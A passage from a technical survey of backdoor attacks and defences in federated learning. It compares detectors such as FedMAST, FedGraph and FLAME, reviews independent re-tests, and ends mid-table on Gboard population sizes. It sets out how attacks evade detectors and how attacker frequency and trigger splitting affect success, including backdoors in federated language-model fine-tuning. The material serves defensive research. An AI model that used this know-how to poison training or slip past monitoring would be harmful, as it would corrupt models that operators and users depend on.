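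To test rarer participation, researchers could fix the number of malicious updates, for example at 20, and vary only the gap between them, using 0, 10 and 100 honest rounds. Measuring the backdoor's success just before and just after each malicious update would separate the gain from the loss. The honest learning rate should stay the same throughout. Because the longest version would run for about 2,000 rounds, all versions should start from a nearly converged model that further training changes little. Each version would also need several runs and a matching run with no malicious updates. If success before each malicious update keeps rising at a gap of 100 rounds, scattered appearances can build up a backdoor. If it returns to the same low level every time, they can't, even if the backdoor lasts a long time after a continuous attack.

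## Tests of whether servers detect the attacks

If a backdoor fades between the attacker's appearances, the attacker has to keep taking part, and each time the server gets another malicious update to inspect. Papers on defences measure stealth by the detection rate, which is the share of malicious updates that the server rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest updates that it rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a server that rejected every update would have a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

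When attackers are rare, a rejection is weak evidence against a client. If a fraction $q$ of all updates is malicious, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $h$, the chance that a rejected update is malicious is

$$\frac{q\,d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,h}$$

Suppose a detector catches every malicious update and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones. If one of the ten clients in every round is an attacker, 53% of the rejected updates are malicious. If the attacker appears in only one round out of 100, just 1% are malicious, so an operator can't reasonably ban clients because their updates were rejected.

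### What detectors compare

The way each attack works suggests which comparison should expose it:

| What the server compares | Attack it should catch | Attack it should miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | Model replacement | PGD, which stays within the limit |
| Direction of the update | Neurotoxin, whose mask turns the update away from honest ones | Constrain-and-scale with a penalty on direction |
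| Groups of similar updates | Several clients planting the same backdoor | A lone attacker |
| Individual layers | The critical-layers attack | Layer-wise alignment, which gives each layer's change an ordinary length |
| A client's earlier updates | An attacker who returns often | An attacker whom the server rarely samples |

Krum and FLAME treat updates that lie close together as honest, while some newer defences treat unusually similar updates as a sign of collusion.

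Attacks that fit the trigger to the model should be hard to catch with any of these comparisons, because the malicious client barely needs to change the model. The papers on the four defences below (FedMAST, FedSurrogate, FAROS and FedGraph) report no tests against such attacks.

### FedMAST and its structural traces

An attacker who hides one abnormality often leaves another, according to Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*. Their defence, FedMAST, measures 22 features of each update. These include its length and direction, how its length is divided among the layers, how closely single layers agree with those of other clients, and whether a few large changes dominate a layer. FedMAST converts each feature $x$ into a score:

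$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the values from their median, and the constant makes $z$ comparable to a number of standard deviations. For example, if five updates have lengths 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the median is 1.1, the MAD is 0.1 and the longest update scores 12.8. With the mean and standard deviation, it would score only 2.0, because the outlier inflates both.

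FedMAST uses three tests, which look for extreme scores within the round, unusual combinations of two features, and departures from updates it accepted in the past. It normally rejects a client that fails at least two. The second test gives features $a$ and $b$ a combined score of $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$. One pair combines an update's distance from past updates and the length of its change in a late layer, to catch an attacker who keeps the whole update small but concentrates it in that layer.

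A separate record follows each client over time. It tracks whether the client's changes are spread more evenly across independent directions within a layer than other clients' changes are. After each appearance, FedMAST updates the client's running score $D$ with the latest measurement $s$:

$$D \to 0.7\,D + 0.3\,s$$

It acts on this score only after the client has appeared five times.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten sampled per round for 200 rounds. In one attack, 3DFed, some malicious clients send backdoored updates while others send decoys.

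| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 1 | 96.5% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 100% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Critical layers | 1 | 100% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| Layer-wise alignment | 3 | 92.3% | 23.8% | 1.6% |
| Split trigger | 4 | 100% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 100% | 9.8% | 1.2% |

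Older defences did much worse. Multi-Krum accepted 57% of the updates from the critical-layers attack, and FLAME accepted 50% of those from the layer-wise alignment attack. Attack success was at least 94% in both cases.

Different signals caught different attacks. Each of the three tests flagged at least 99.5% of Neurotoxin's updates, which fits the earlier point that its mask makes a backdoor durable but doesn't disguise it. Each test flagged fewer than 2% of the malicious updates from layer-wise alignment, while the running score flagged 89%. All three tests flagged 100% of 3DFed's updates, and the running score flagged none. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the running score in a separate comparison, detection of layer-wise alignment fell from 99.7% to 29.6%, and attack success rose from 1.2% to 24.1%.

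That dependence matters when attackers rarely take part. In the experiment, an average client reaches five appearances after about 50 rounds. In a phone network that samples 1,000 of ten million devices each round, reaching five would take about 50,000 rounds. Until then, the server would have to rely on the tests that caught almost none of the layer-wise alignment attacks. The running score also needs a stable identifier for each client, and Subramanian and colleagues leave attackers who rejoin under new identities for future work.

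The low success rates are only partly due to detection. When a round looks suspicious, FedMAST takes the median of the accepted updates instead of their average. It did so in 98% of the rounds with layer-wise alignment. It also started with records from 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without those records, it accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds and rejected all 98 that followed. FedMAST also resisted an attack designed with knowledge of how it works.

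The split-trigger test suggests that FedMAST rejects more honest updates in rounds without attackers. In 98.9% of the attack rounds, it made no mistakes of either kind, so it can have rejected at most about 1% of the honest updates in those rounds. Over the whole run it rejected 4.2% of honest updates, so most of its false alarms must have come before the attack began. A likely reason is that FedMAST judges clients largely against others in the same round, so mildly unusual honest updates stand out more when there are no malicious ones. If attackers rarely take part, most rounds will have no malicious updates.

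### FedSurrogate and FAROS

FedSurrogate, which compares clients on the layers where their updates disagree most, had a lower false-alarm rate. In the main tests by Abacha and colleagues, four of 20 clients were malicious and all 20 took part in every round. Across four image datasets and three attacks, the defence detected 98.8% to 100% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of honest ones.

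FLAME caught nearly every attacker in the same tests but rejected 31% to 32% of honest clients. It accepts the largest group of similar updates, which must come from more than half the clients. With 20 clients, the smallest possible group is 11, and accepting 11 of the 16 honest clients means rejecting 31% of them. FLAME therefore seems to have accepted little more than the minimum.

Abacha and colleagues also tested FedSurrogate against the critical-layers attack. On CIFAR-10, detection fell to 95.5% and false alarms rose to 16.4%, though attack success was only 1.1%. In a test with ordinary trigger training, FedSurrogate worked well until attackers made up 35% of clients. Attack success rose to 15% when they made up 40% and to 75% at 45%.

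Like FedMAST, FedSurrogate builds up a score for each client over many rounds, which is easy when every client takes part in all 100. According to the FedSurrogate paper's explanation, honest clients should have high scores, but the printed rule contradicts this by restoring the suspects with the lowest scores.

The defence FAROS (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions of clients' updates. It first exaggerates differences within each update by raising the size of every entry to a power. With a power of 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the first is nine times the second instead of three times. It uses a higher power when the round's updates are more alike, since a stealthy attacker imitates honest clients. FAROS then averages the updates that agree best with the rest and accepts a fixed number of updates closest in direction to that average.

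The tests used 200 clients, with 20 sampled per round, and included PGD with an edge-case backdoor. On CIFAR-10, FAROS reduced that attack's success rate from 64% to 2.7% according to the results table, or 4.7% according to the text. Hu and colleagues report neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how many honest clients were wrongly flagged in achieving the low success rates. They also don't state the attacker share, and take their attack settings from an earlier paper on a defence called Scope.

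Accepting a fixed number of updates guarantees false alarms. If FAROS accepted 15 of 20 updates, it would reject 25% of honest updates in every round without an attacker. Multi-Krum also accepted a fixed number in the FedMAST tests, five out of ten, so it rejected about half of the honest updates however similar they were. These comparisons all come from papers that propose the newer defences, whereas Dao and colleagues' BackFed compares detectors under common settings.

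### One, two or three attackers

Fewer attackers may be harder to detect but also achieve less. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest figures on this trade-off. It covers federated fine-tuning of language models, in which organisations jointly adapt an existing model by training a small set of added weights.

Their defence, FedGraph, assumes that malicious clients send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates vary. It links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. For each client, it then calculates the client's number of links, how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. It groups clients by these three numbers and rejects those outside the main group. In one example, the four malicious clients were all linked to one another, and the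 six honest clients had no links. A lone attacker among unlinked honest clients would have no links either, so the three numbers would not distinguish it from them.

With four malicious clients out of ten, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. With fewer, the averages over five kinds of trigger were as follows, with ranges in brackets:

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FedGraph |
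|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% (30–40%) | 12% | 10% (0–37%) | 0.4% |
| 2 | 85% (80–90%) | 7% | 16% (2–36%) | 0% |
| 3 | 65% (17–80%) | 6% | 38% (4–73%) | 7% |

A lone attacker usually escaped detection but seldom planted a working backdoor, even without a defence. Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers have to trade effectiveness against stealth. Scaling up the updates of a few malicious clients didn't avoid this trade-off, because doubling the size of the updates made the model produce repetitive nonsense.

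But the trend is uneven. With three attackers, FedGraph caught only 17% of the updates for a trigger that mentions the current year, and the attack succeeded slightly more often with the defence (34%) than without it (31%). The rates for a lone attacker also come from very little data, since the experiment ran for ten rounds and 30% means three updates out of ten.

Poisoning fewer examples gained the attacker less stealth than reducing the number of attackers. When the poisoned share of a malicious client's data fell from 80% to 20%, average attack success without a defence dropped from 75% to 28%, while FedGraph's detection rate fell only from 94% to 87%. (These averages come from the paper's table. The text gives 38% instead of 28%.)

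The poor quality of the models is another reason for caution, because attacks and detectors may behave differently when the fine-tuning works. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, and uniform guessing gives a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of about 256,000 under plain averaging, which is worse than uniform guessing, and 353 under FedGraph.

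All ten clients took part in every round, so the experiment varies the number of attackers, not how often the server samples them. Rare sampling should produce similar conditions for FedGraph. If attackers are a small share of clients and the server samples few clients per round, a round with any attackers would nearly always have only one. But a lone attacker who sends ten updates over 1,000 rounds, with honest training in between, would probably do even worse than one who sends them in ten consecutive rounds.

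This trade-off also depends on the detector. FedMAST detected every update from a lone attacker using Neurotoxin or the critical-layers attack, because its tests do not rely on comparing several malicious clients.

### The honest clients that detectors reject

An occasional false alarm does an honest client little harm because the server will sample it again, but repeated rejection keeps the client's data out of the model. In one test with layer-wise alignment and more uneven data, FedMAST rejected updates from five honest clients 83% of the time, compared with 19% for other honest clients. Those five accounted for 8% of appearances by honest clients but 28% of the false alarms.

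Nothing obvious about these clients' data explains why the server repeatedly excluded them. Their mix of image classes was about as varied as everyone else's, and the largest class made up 43% of their images, compared with 46% for clients overall. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly during the attack, from 95.7% to 95.3%, so an operator who watched that number alone would not notice the repeated exclusions.

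In the edge-case study, Krum excluded all ten honest clients that held unusual data, in this case images of Southwest planes. Wang and colleagues found that Multi-Krum occasionally accepted these clients' updates, but only when the server sampled several of them in the same round, so that their updates resembled one another. Whether Multi-Krum accepts an honest minority's updates can therefore depend on chance, as it can for attackers, who also do better when several are sampled together.

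Wang and colleagues then measured the effect on the finished model. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. An attacker poisoned its own data for 50 rounds. They measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected the client with the WOW planes, and the model classified those planes poorly. Without a defence, the model was fairer but had the backdoor.

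The experiment exaggerates the role of unusual data, because Krum accepts only one update per round. Even if it chose at random, each of the 90 clients would have a 57% chance of never having an update accepted in 50 rounds. Multi-Krum accepts several updates per round, so its result is better evidence that the filters penalise unusual data.

### Detection under secure aggregation

FedMAST, FedSurrogate, FAROS and FedGraph all work only if the server can read individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Running them on encrypted updates would have the prohibitive overhead that Lycklama and colleagues warn of. FedGraph and FedSurrogate compare every pair of clients. With 1,000 clients, that means 499,500 comparisons, each involving millions of weights.

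A norm bound is much easier to check because it depends only on the client's own update. In RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, each client sends a commitment, a cryptographic value that hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. The client also sends a proof that the committed update is within the bound. The server discards any update whose proof fails and flags the client. It can also add the commitments together without opening them and check the result against the total of the updates, while each update stays hidden.

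The server also has to check the masks. In the earlier example of secure aggregation, client C subtracts masks of 81 and 15 from its update. If C proved that its update was small but then subtracted an extra 30, the masks would no longer cancel and the total would be off by 30. RoFL prevents this by verifying that all the masks add up to the value the server removes at the end.

The bound is also hard to set because the server can't measure how long honest updates are. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the lengths of their own updates and that the server set the bound at a small multiple of the median. Suppose four honest clients report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker reports 100. The median is 1.0, so a multiple of 1.5 gives a bound of 1.5. The server doesn't need to verify the reports as long as most clients are honest, and a client gives away little by revealing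 only a length.

A proved bound on update length catches only updates that are too long, so the server can't use any of the other signals in the table of comparisons. But the bound is less likely to exclude honest clients with unusual data. They can shorten their updates to fit it and still take part, though an attacker using PGD can do the same.

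## Independent re-tests under common settings

Researchers who propose an attack or a defence choose their own client numbers, attack schedules and learning rates, and these settings can favour the new method. Three studies re-ran published attacks under settings that the attacks' designers had not chosen. Dao and colleagues built a single framework, BackFed, and tested many attacks and defences in it. Lachnit and Karame varied how the honest clients train. Lian, Zeng and Wang, in *SoK*, separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. Earlier comparisons had made both changes at once.

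### Many attacks under one schedule

In BackFed's main tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients and the server sampled clients at random. On CIFAR-10, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round, so at least one malicious client took part in about two-thirds of rounds. Dao and colleagues first trained the network with only honest clients until it was 74% accurate. They then trained it further with each defence switched on, so that it adapted to the defence before the attack began. Malicious clients attacked for 300 rounds, poisoning 20 of every 64 training images, and honest clients then continued alone for another 300.

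The table gives average attack success over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The split pattern, with one piece for each malicious client, comes from *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020). FoolsGold is a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble one another.

| Server's rule | Fixed pattern | Split pattern (DBA) | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
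|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58% | 38% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 10% | 47% | 90% | 100% |
| Median | 60% | 16% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 81% | 62% | 54% | 99% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 42% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 23% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 2% | 33% | 32% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11% | 23% | 3% | 65% | 61% |

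The two attacks that fit their triggers to the model, A3FL and IBA, did best. Clipping barely affected them or the edge-case backdoor. It also did little against the fixed-pattern attack, although it stops the single-shot version.

The fixed pattern succeeded more often under some rules meant to resist attacks than under plain averaging. The server's step size may explain this. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the rules that use one, and a small step slows both the planting and the removal of a backdoor. This fits the results for plain averaging and clipping, where the backdoor had moderate success but lasted 263 and 127 rounds, respectively. Under the trimmed mean, it succeeded more often but lasted only 20 rounds. If this explanation is right, some of the differences in the table come from the step size rather than the defences.

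The ranking also changes with the dataset. On handwriting from 3,550 people, with 30 sampled per round, A3FL reached 60% under plain averaging, slightly less than the fixed pattern's 65%. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small grey images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger, though IBA still reached 98%. Under Krum, the fixed pattern reached only 0.2%, but the edge-case backdoor reached 96.5%. The single-shot attack succeeded against Krum on CIFAR-10 but reached only 0.6% on handwriting, so Dao and colleagues' conclusion that Krum fails against single-shot attacks holds only for CIFAR-10.

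In the handwriting tests, robust learning rate kept every attack except IBA below 1%, which makes it look like the strongest defence. However, a handwriting model that Dao and colleagues trained from scratch under this rule was only 28% accurate, compared with 75% under plain averaging, 73% under clipping and 10% under FoolsGold.

BackFed also includes two text tasks, word prediction on Reddit and sentiment classification of tweets. Dao and colleagues tested only model replacement on them, without a defence. The attack's success rate stayed above 95% during 200 rounds of attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. With 10% of clients malicious and 100 Reddit users sampled per round, about ten attackers took part in every round, so this result is unsurprising.

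### Detectors that rejected the updates but not the trigger

BackFed also measures how well filters identify malicious updates. The table covers five of the six filters that Dao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. DeepSight inspects and groups the clients' models. BackdoorIndicator gives the global model an extra task based on unusual data and uses performance on that task to find backdoors. FLDetector predicts each client's update from earlier ones and flags updates that don't match the prediction.

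| Detector | Malicious updates rejected, fixed pattern | Rejected updates that were malicious, fixed pattern | Attack success, fixed pattern | Malicious updates rejected, IBA | Attack success, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 83% | 12% | 82% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 67% | 11% | 82% | 99% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 20% | 40% | 52% | 20% | 100% |
| FLAME | 12% | 4% | 84% | 11% | 100% |
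| DeepSight | 10% | 7% | 68% | 1% | 100% |

In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the updates are malicious on average, so about 15% of the updates rejected by a random filter would be malicious. FLAME did worse than that. BackdoorIndicator's results resemble those of a filter that rejects almost everything. In attack-free rounds on handwriting data, it rejected 99% of honest updates.

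In every round, Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates, which no real server would have, and it rejected that many. For each malicious update it missed, it therefore rejected an honest one, which is why its two percentages for the fixed pattern are equal. It also could not reject any honest updates in a round without attackers. Even with this help, it rejected only 26% of fixed-pattern updates and 2% of edge-case updates on handwriting, where DeepSight rejected 94% and 57%.

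According to the paper's text, Multi-Krum reduced the success rates of the fixed, split and edge-case attacks to below 20% on CIFAR-10, but the paper's table lists 35.4% for the edge-case attack.

Multi-Krum rejected 84.5% of A3FL's updates and 82% of IBA's, about the same as for the fixed pattern, although Dao and colleagues conclude that both attacks defeat all the detectors and that detection falls to near-random levels. IBA succeeded despite these rejections. Under BackdoorIndicator, its success rate reached 100% although the server rejected 99% of its updates, so nearly all of its success must have come from the trigger itself. IBA's trigger had already reached up to 60% before any poisoning, and its generator can keep adapting to the global model. A filter that also rejects most honest updates may help the generator, because the global model then changes less. A3FL's success rate fell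 to 17% under the same detector, so its success depended much more on malicious updates.

### Errors in the code

Independent re-tests can also uncover mistakes. Most of the attack code that Dao and colleagues examined adds the trigger to an image after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values for the network. A real attacker can change only the image, before that step. The error they corrected in A3FL allowed trigger values between −2 and 2, when by their account the valid range is 0 to 1, so an attacker could have used colours that no image can contain.

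They found that the code for another attack, 3DFed, miscalculated distances between groups of updates in the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates. The Neurotoxin code used the same data for poisoned training and for testing, so a high score could partly reflect memorised images.

Neurotoxin and Chameleon also depended on all malicious clients training on the same dataset. Both attacks did worse when Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client different data. Each client then calculates a different mask or learns different image features, so the attackers' changes point in different directions and spread over more of the network, including parts that honest clients use. An attacker who fully controls several devices could copy one dataset to all of them, but a paper should state that its attack requires this.

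Lian and colleagues found a different weakness in Neurotoxin. They tested a single attacker, so there was no second mask to conflict with the first, and the server sampled that attacker in about one round in ten. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, their version of Neurotoxin did about 8 percentage points worse than an unmasked attack when the attack ended and 4 points worse after 100 honest rounds. They caution that their version may underperform the original because they did not tune it the same way.

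Re-tests can contain errors too. In Lian and colleagues' first implementation, the defences processed weights and batch-normalisation statistics in the same way, although these statistics are running averages that a network stores about its own signals. With this error, all 20 ResNet-18 runs with FLAME broke down within eight rounds. Fixing it raised the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted from about 26% to about 60%.

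After the correction, FLAME accepted 22% of the malicious updates in their full-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, while in BackFed it accepted 88% of those from the fixed-pattern attack. Both studies used ResNet-18 and 100 clients, sampled ten clients per round, and had similarly uneven data. They differed in the number of attackers, the number of poisoned images and training details, and neither study explains the gap. A detection rate from a single implementation is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works in general.

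### The participation that attack papers assume

Lachnit and Karame found 182 papers on attacks and defences in federated learning at leading conferences between 2019 and 2024. They kept the 15 that proposed a new backdoor attack on a classification task and had published code.

The table lists the participation each paper assumes, with the percentages for pools calculated from the sampling formula. It includes several attacks not discussed earlier. DarkFed trains on synthetic data because its attacker has no examples of the real task. In CerP, colluding clients share an optimised trigger. LIE, short for "a little is enough", is meant to get past defences with small changes. Of the attacks in the last two rows, one is an early model-poisoning attack that closely resembles model replacement, and the other is an optimisation-based attack that requires knowledge of honest updates.

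| Attack | Clients (sampled per round) | Assumed participation | Rounds with an attacker | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 100 (10) | Every round | 100% | 70 rounds |
| Neurotoxin | 1,000 (10) | Every round | 100% | 250 rounds |
| Chameleon | 100 (10) | Every round | 100% | 230 rounds |
| FCBA | 100 (10) | Every second round | 50% | 27 rounds |
| Edge cases | 200 (10) | Every tenth round | 10% | Whole run |
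| IBA | 200 (10) | Every tenth round | 10% | Whole run |
| 3DFed | 100 (100) | Pool of 30% | 100% | 30 rounds |
| LIE | 51 (51) | Pool of 24% | 100% | Whole run |
| DarkFed | 20 (20) | Pool of 20% | 100% | 100 rounds |
| Sign-flipping | 20 (10) | Pool of 20% | 96% | Whole run |
| CerP | 100 (20) | Pool of 4% | 60% | 330 rounds |
| A3FL | 100 (10) | Pool of 5% | 42% | 100 rounds |
| Model replacement | 100 (10) | Pool of 1% | One round only | 1 round |
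| Early model poisoning | 10 (10) | Every round | 100% | Whole run |
| Optimisation-based | Not available | Pool of 5–30% | Unknown | Whole run |

In all seven fixed-frequency attacks, attackers take part at least once every ten rounds. The attacker pools range from 1% to 30% of clients, and only model replacement, a single-shot attack, uses a pool below 4%. These figures cover only the main settings and leave out side experiments, such as the edge-case study's test of one attack every 100 rounds.

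### How honest clients train

The same 15 papers vary widely in how honest clients train. To measure the effect, Lachnit and Karame re-ran four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 10% pool, again sampling ten of 100 clients per round. They changed one of the honest clients' training settings at a time and let the attacker try several values for its own settings. The table shows how far the attacker's best result fell.

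| Attack | Honest learning rate raised from 0.05 to 0.5 | Honest passes through local data raised from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 4 points | 13 points |
| Chameleon | 52 points | 62 points |
| DarkFed | 41 points | 35 points |
| FCBA | 32 points | 27 points |

A learning rate that is too high harms the main task, but at 0.2 the model was about as accurate as at 0.05 and resisted backdoors much better. Smaller training batches also helped, particularly after the attackers had left.

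Lachnit and Karame then looked for one combination of settings that would work against all four attacks, even when attackers retuned their own training in response. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that decays slowly, ten passes through the local data per round and batches of 32 images. Without any other defence, these settings cut A3FL's lifespan from 1,000 rounds to 14 and lowered main-task accuracy by 2.9 percentage points during the attack. They stopped measuring at 1,000 rounds, so the true reduction in lifespan may be larger.

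While the attackers were present, however, A3FL's average success fell only from 96% to 85%. Better settings for honest clients mainly made the model forget the backdoor faster. This matters most for attackers the server rarely samples. An attacker who returns after 100 rounds gains little from a backdoor that fell below 50% success within 14, although some of its effect may remain.

Under the common settings, Chameleon's success rate during the attack fell from 72% to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and its lifespan fell from 312 rounds to zero. Even the 312 rounds it lasted under its original settings is far short of the 1,106 that Dai and Li reported for one of their backdoors. However, Dai and Li had an attacker in every one of 230 rounds, while Lachnit and Karame allowed only 100 rounds of attack.

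The recommended settings did not help in every case. When the server used Krum, A3FL's success rose from 16% under the original settings to 57% under the recommended ones with an attacker who had retuned its training. FCBA, which scales up its updates, failed as a backdoor when no defence was active, but it reduced main-task accuracy to about 12%, which left the model useless.

Lachnit and Karame also say that the recommended settings add little or no computation because training needs fewer rounds. In their example, the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each sampled client made ten passes through its data per round instead of two. That more than triples the local training, from 494 passes to 1,640, which could be an obstacle on phones.

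### More attackers or a split trigger?

DBA became a standard test for defences because its original experiments suggested that splitting a trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. Those experiments compared four attackers, each with one piece of the trigger, to one attacker with the whole trigger. The total number of trigger pixels was the same, but the four attackers sent more malicious updates. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed attacks and found none that compared split and whole triggers used by the same attackers.

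They ran that comparison in 875 simulations, with the same clients, data and sampling sequence in each matched set. The main versions were:

- one attacker with the whole trigger;
- four attackers, each with the whole trigger;
- four attackers, each with a different piece.

The difference between the first two versions measures the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of splitting. In the main tests, the server sampled ten of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds. The lone attacker therefore sent about 20 updates, and the four attackers sent about 80 in total. Honest clients then trained without the attackers for 100 rounds.

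Adding attackers raised success in every configuration and every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. (The highest figure comes from a test with 14 attackers.) Splitting the trigger mattered much less. It changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity for tuning. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the results were:

| Attackers and trigger | Success at the end of the attack | Success after 100 honest rounds |
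|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | 52% | 17% |
| Four, whole trigger | 87% | 53% |
| Four, split trigger | 86% | 44% |

It matters that both triggers were tuned equally. Lian and colleagues had at first chosen a length of malicious training that suited the whole trigger, and in small networks the split trigger trailed it by up to 56 points. The gap disappeared when they let the attackers train for longer. BackFed's finding that a split pattern is weaker than a whole one may also depend on how long the malicious clients trained.

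Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart. In DBA's layout, which places them close together, the split trigger did worse than the whole trigger after 100 honest rounds. With the same pieces in the four corners of the image, it did 17 points better. Lian and colleagues don't know whether the distance between the pieces or their position at the edges causes the difference.

After training on separate pieces of the trigger, the most effective single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% after training on the whole trigger. The split attack therefore plants several partly working triggers, and a defence that blocks only the full pattern could leave one of them active. Lian and colleagues checked for such leftover triggers after repairing attacked models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model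 to ignore it, but found none. In the corner layout, however, the split backdoor kept 58% success after the repair, compared with 35% for the whole one.

The re-tests showed no sign that splitting the trigger makes updates harder to filter. On CIFAR-10, for example, FLTrust accepted 58% of the split-trigger updates and 64% of the whole-trigger ones.

### Counting malicious updates

Another experiment by Lian and colleagues separates the number of attackers from the number of malicious updates. Four attackers each sent one scaled-up update, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, as in one of DBA's original designs. Lian and colleagues compared this group with a lone attacker who sent one such update and a lone attacker who sent all four.

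After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with the whole trigger were 23 points ahead of a lone attacker who had sent one update, but only 6.1 points ahead of a lone attacker who had sent four. Immediately after the last malicious update, the lone attacker who sent four had been 3.5 points ahead of the group. The two lone attackers each made up 1% of clients, yet their results after the honest rounds differed by about 17 points. The four attackers made up 4% of clients and did only slightly better than the lone attacker who sent as many updates. The number of malicious updates therefore predicted the outcome much better than the attackers' share of clients did.

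Under random sampling, the expected number of malicious updates is the average number of attackers per round multiplied by the number of rounds. Over 200 rounds, a 1% share of attackers gives an expected 20 malicious updates if the server samples ten clients per round and 2,000 if it samples 1,000, so readers can't work out the number from a paper that reports only the share. If the researchers force attackers into certain rounds, the share doesn't determine the number at all. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of malicious updates sent, the number of poisoned examples behind them, the updates' total weight in the averages, and how many updates the defence accepted.

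Papers that use DBA to test other attacks or defences often leave out details of how attackers took part. In a sample of 15 such papers, Lian and colleagues found that four did not state the number of attackers and eight did not say whether the server sampled the attackers or the researchers forced them into rounds.

The number of updates is not enough by itself, because their timing matters too. Lian and colleagues repeated their main tests with attackers in every round of a 20-round attack, which gave the same expected number of malicious updates as random sampling over 200 rounds. The results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 were:

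| Malicious updates | Spread over | Success at the end of the attack | Success after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20, from one attacker | 200 rounds | 52% | 17% |
| 20, from one attacker | 20 rounds | 74% | 16% |
| About 80, from four attackers | 200 rounds | 87% | 53% |
| 80, from four attackers | 20 rounds | 92% | 32% |

Concentrated attacks reached higher success, but the spread-out attack by four clients lasted much better. The forgetting model predicts the opposite, because it assumes a constant rate of fading, so the backdoor that starts higher should stay higher. Backdoors that build up alongside honest training may end up in weights that honest clients change less. The model also trained for 180 more rounds during the longer attack, which may have brought it closer to convergence and made later honest updates smaller.

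This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of gaps between attacks, but the lone attacker's average gap was only about ten rounds. Each result is also an average over five runs, and the timing of the last malicious update varied under random sampling.

### The distance from a large network

None of the three studies tests a repeated attack as rare as one round in 100. Lian and colleagues tested the rarest, with a lone attacker whom the server sampled in 10% of rounds. Attackers took part in about two-thirds of rounds in both BackFed's main CIFAR-10 tests and Lachnit and Karame's. The tests also mostly use small images. Many of the original papers used 20 to 100 clients, and most of the re-tests used 100. Lachnit and Karame warn that their recommended settings may not carry over to text generation or other kinds of network.

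The attacker shares are even further from what is plausible in a large network. In a system with ten million phones, even Lian and colleagues' single client in 100 would be 100,000 phones. If an attacker controlled 100 phones and the system sampled 1,000 per round, the attacker would need about 2,000 rounds to send the 20 updates that Lian and colleagues' attacker sent in 200 rounds. Each update would count for a thousandth of its round's average instead of a tenth, so the attack's total weight would be a hundred times smaller unless the attacker scaled up its updates.

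## What is known about deployed systems

Google's papers on its Gboard keyboard give enough detail to estimate how often an attacker could take part in a real system. Each training round uses several times more phones than the 100 to 1,000 that Sun and colleagues described in 2019, and some of the populations these phones are drawn from are much smaller than ten million.

### Populations and round sizes

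*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that Google's system had about ten million daily active devices, spread over several applications. At that time, a few hundred devices per round were enough for most models. Differential privacy raised that number, because its noise does less harm when more devices contribute. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google requires differential privacy for all new federated language models in the keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports training more than twenty such models with at least 6,500 phones per round.

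Gboard trains separate models for different languages and countries, so the population an attacker joins is much smaller than the app's total. The table lists five of the next-word prediction models. The last column is the average wait between a phone's turns if the server sampled 6,500 phones uniformly at random each round.

| Language and country | Estimated phones | Rounds of training | Fewest rounds between one phone's turns | Most turns for one phone | Average wait under uniform sampling |
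|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 54 | 8 | 128 rounds |
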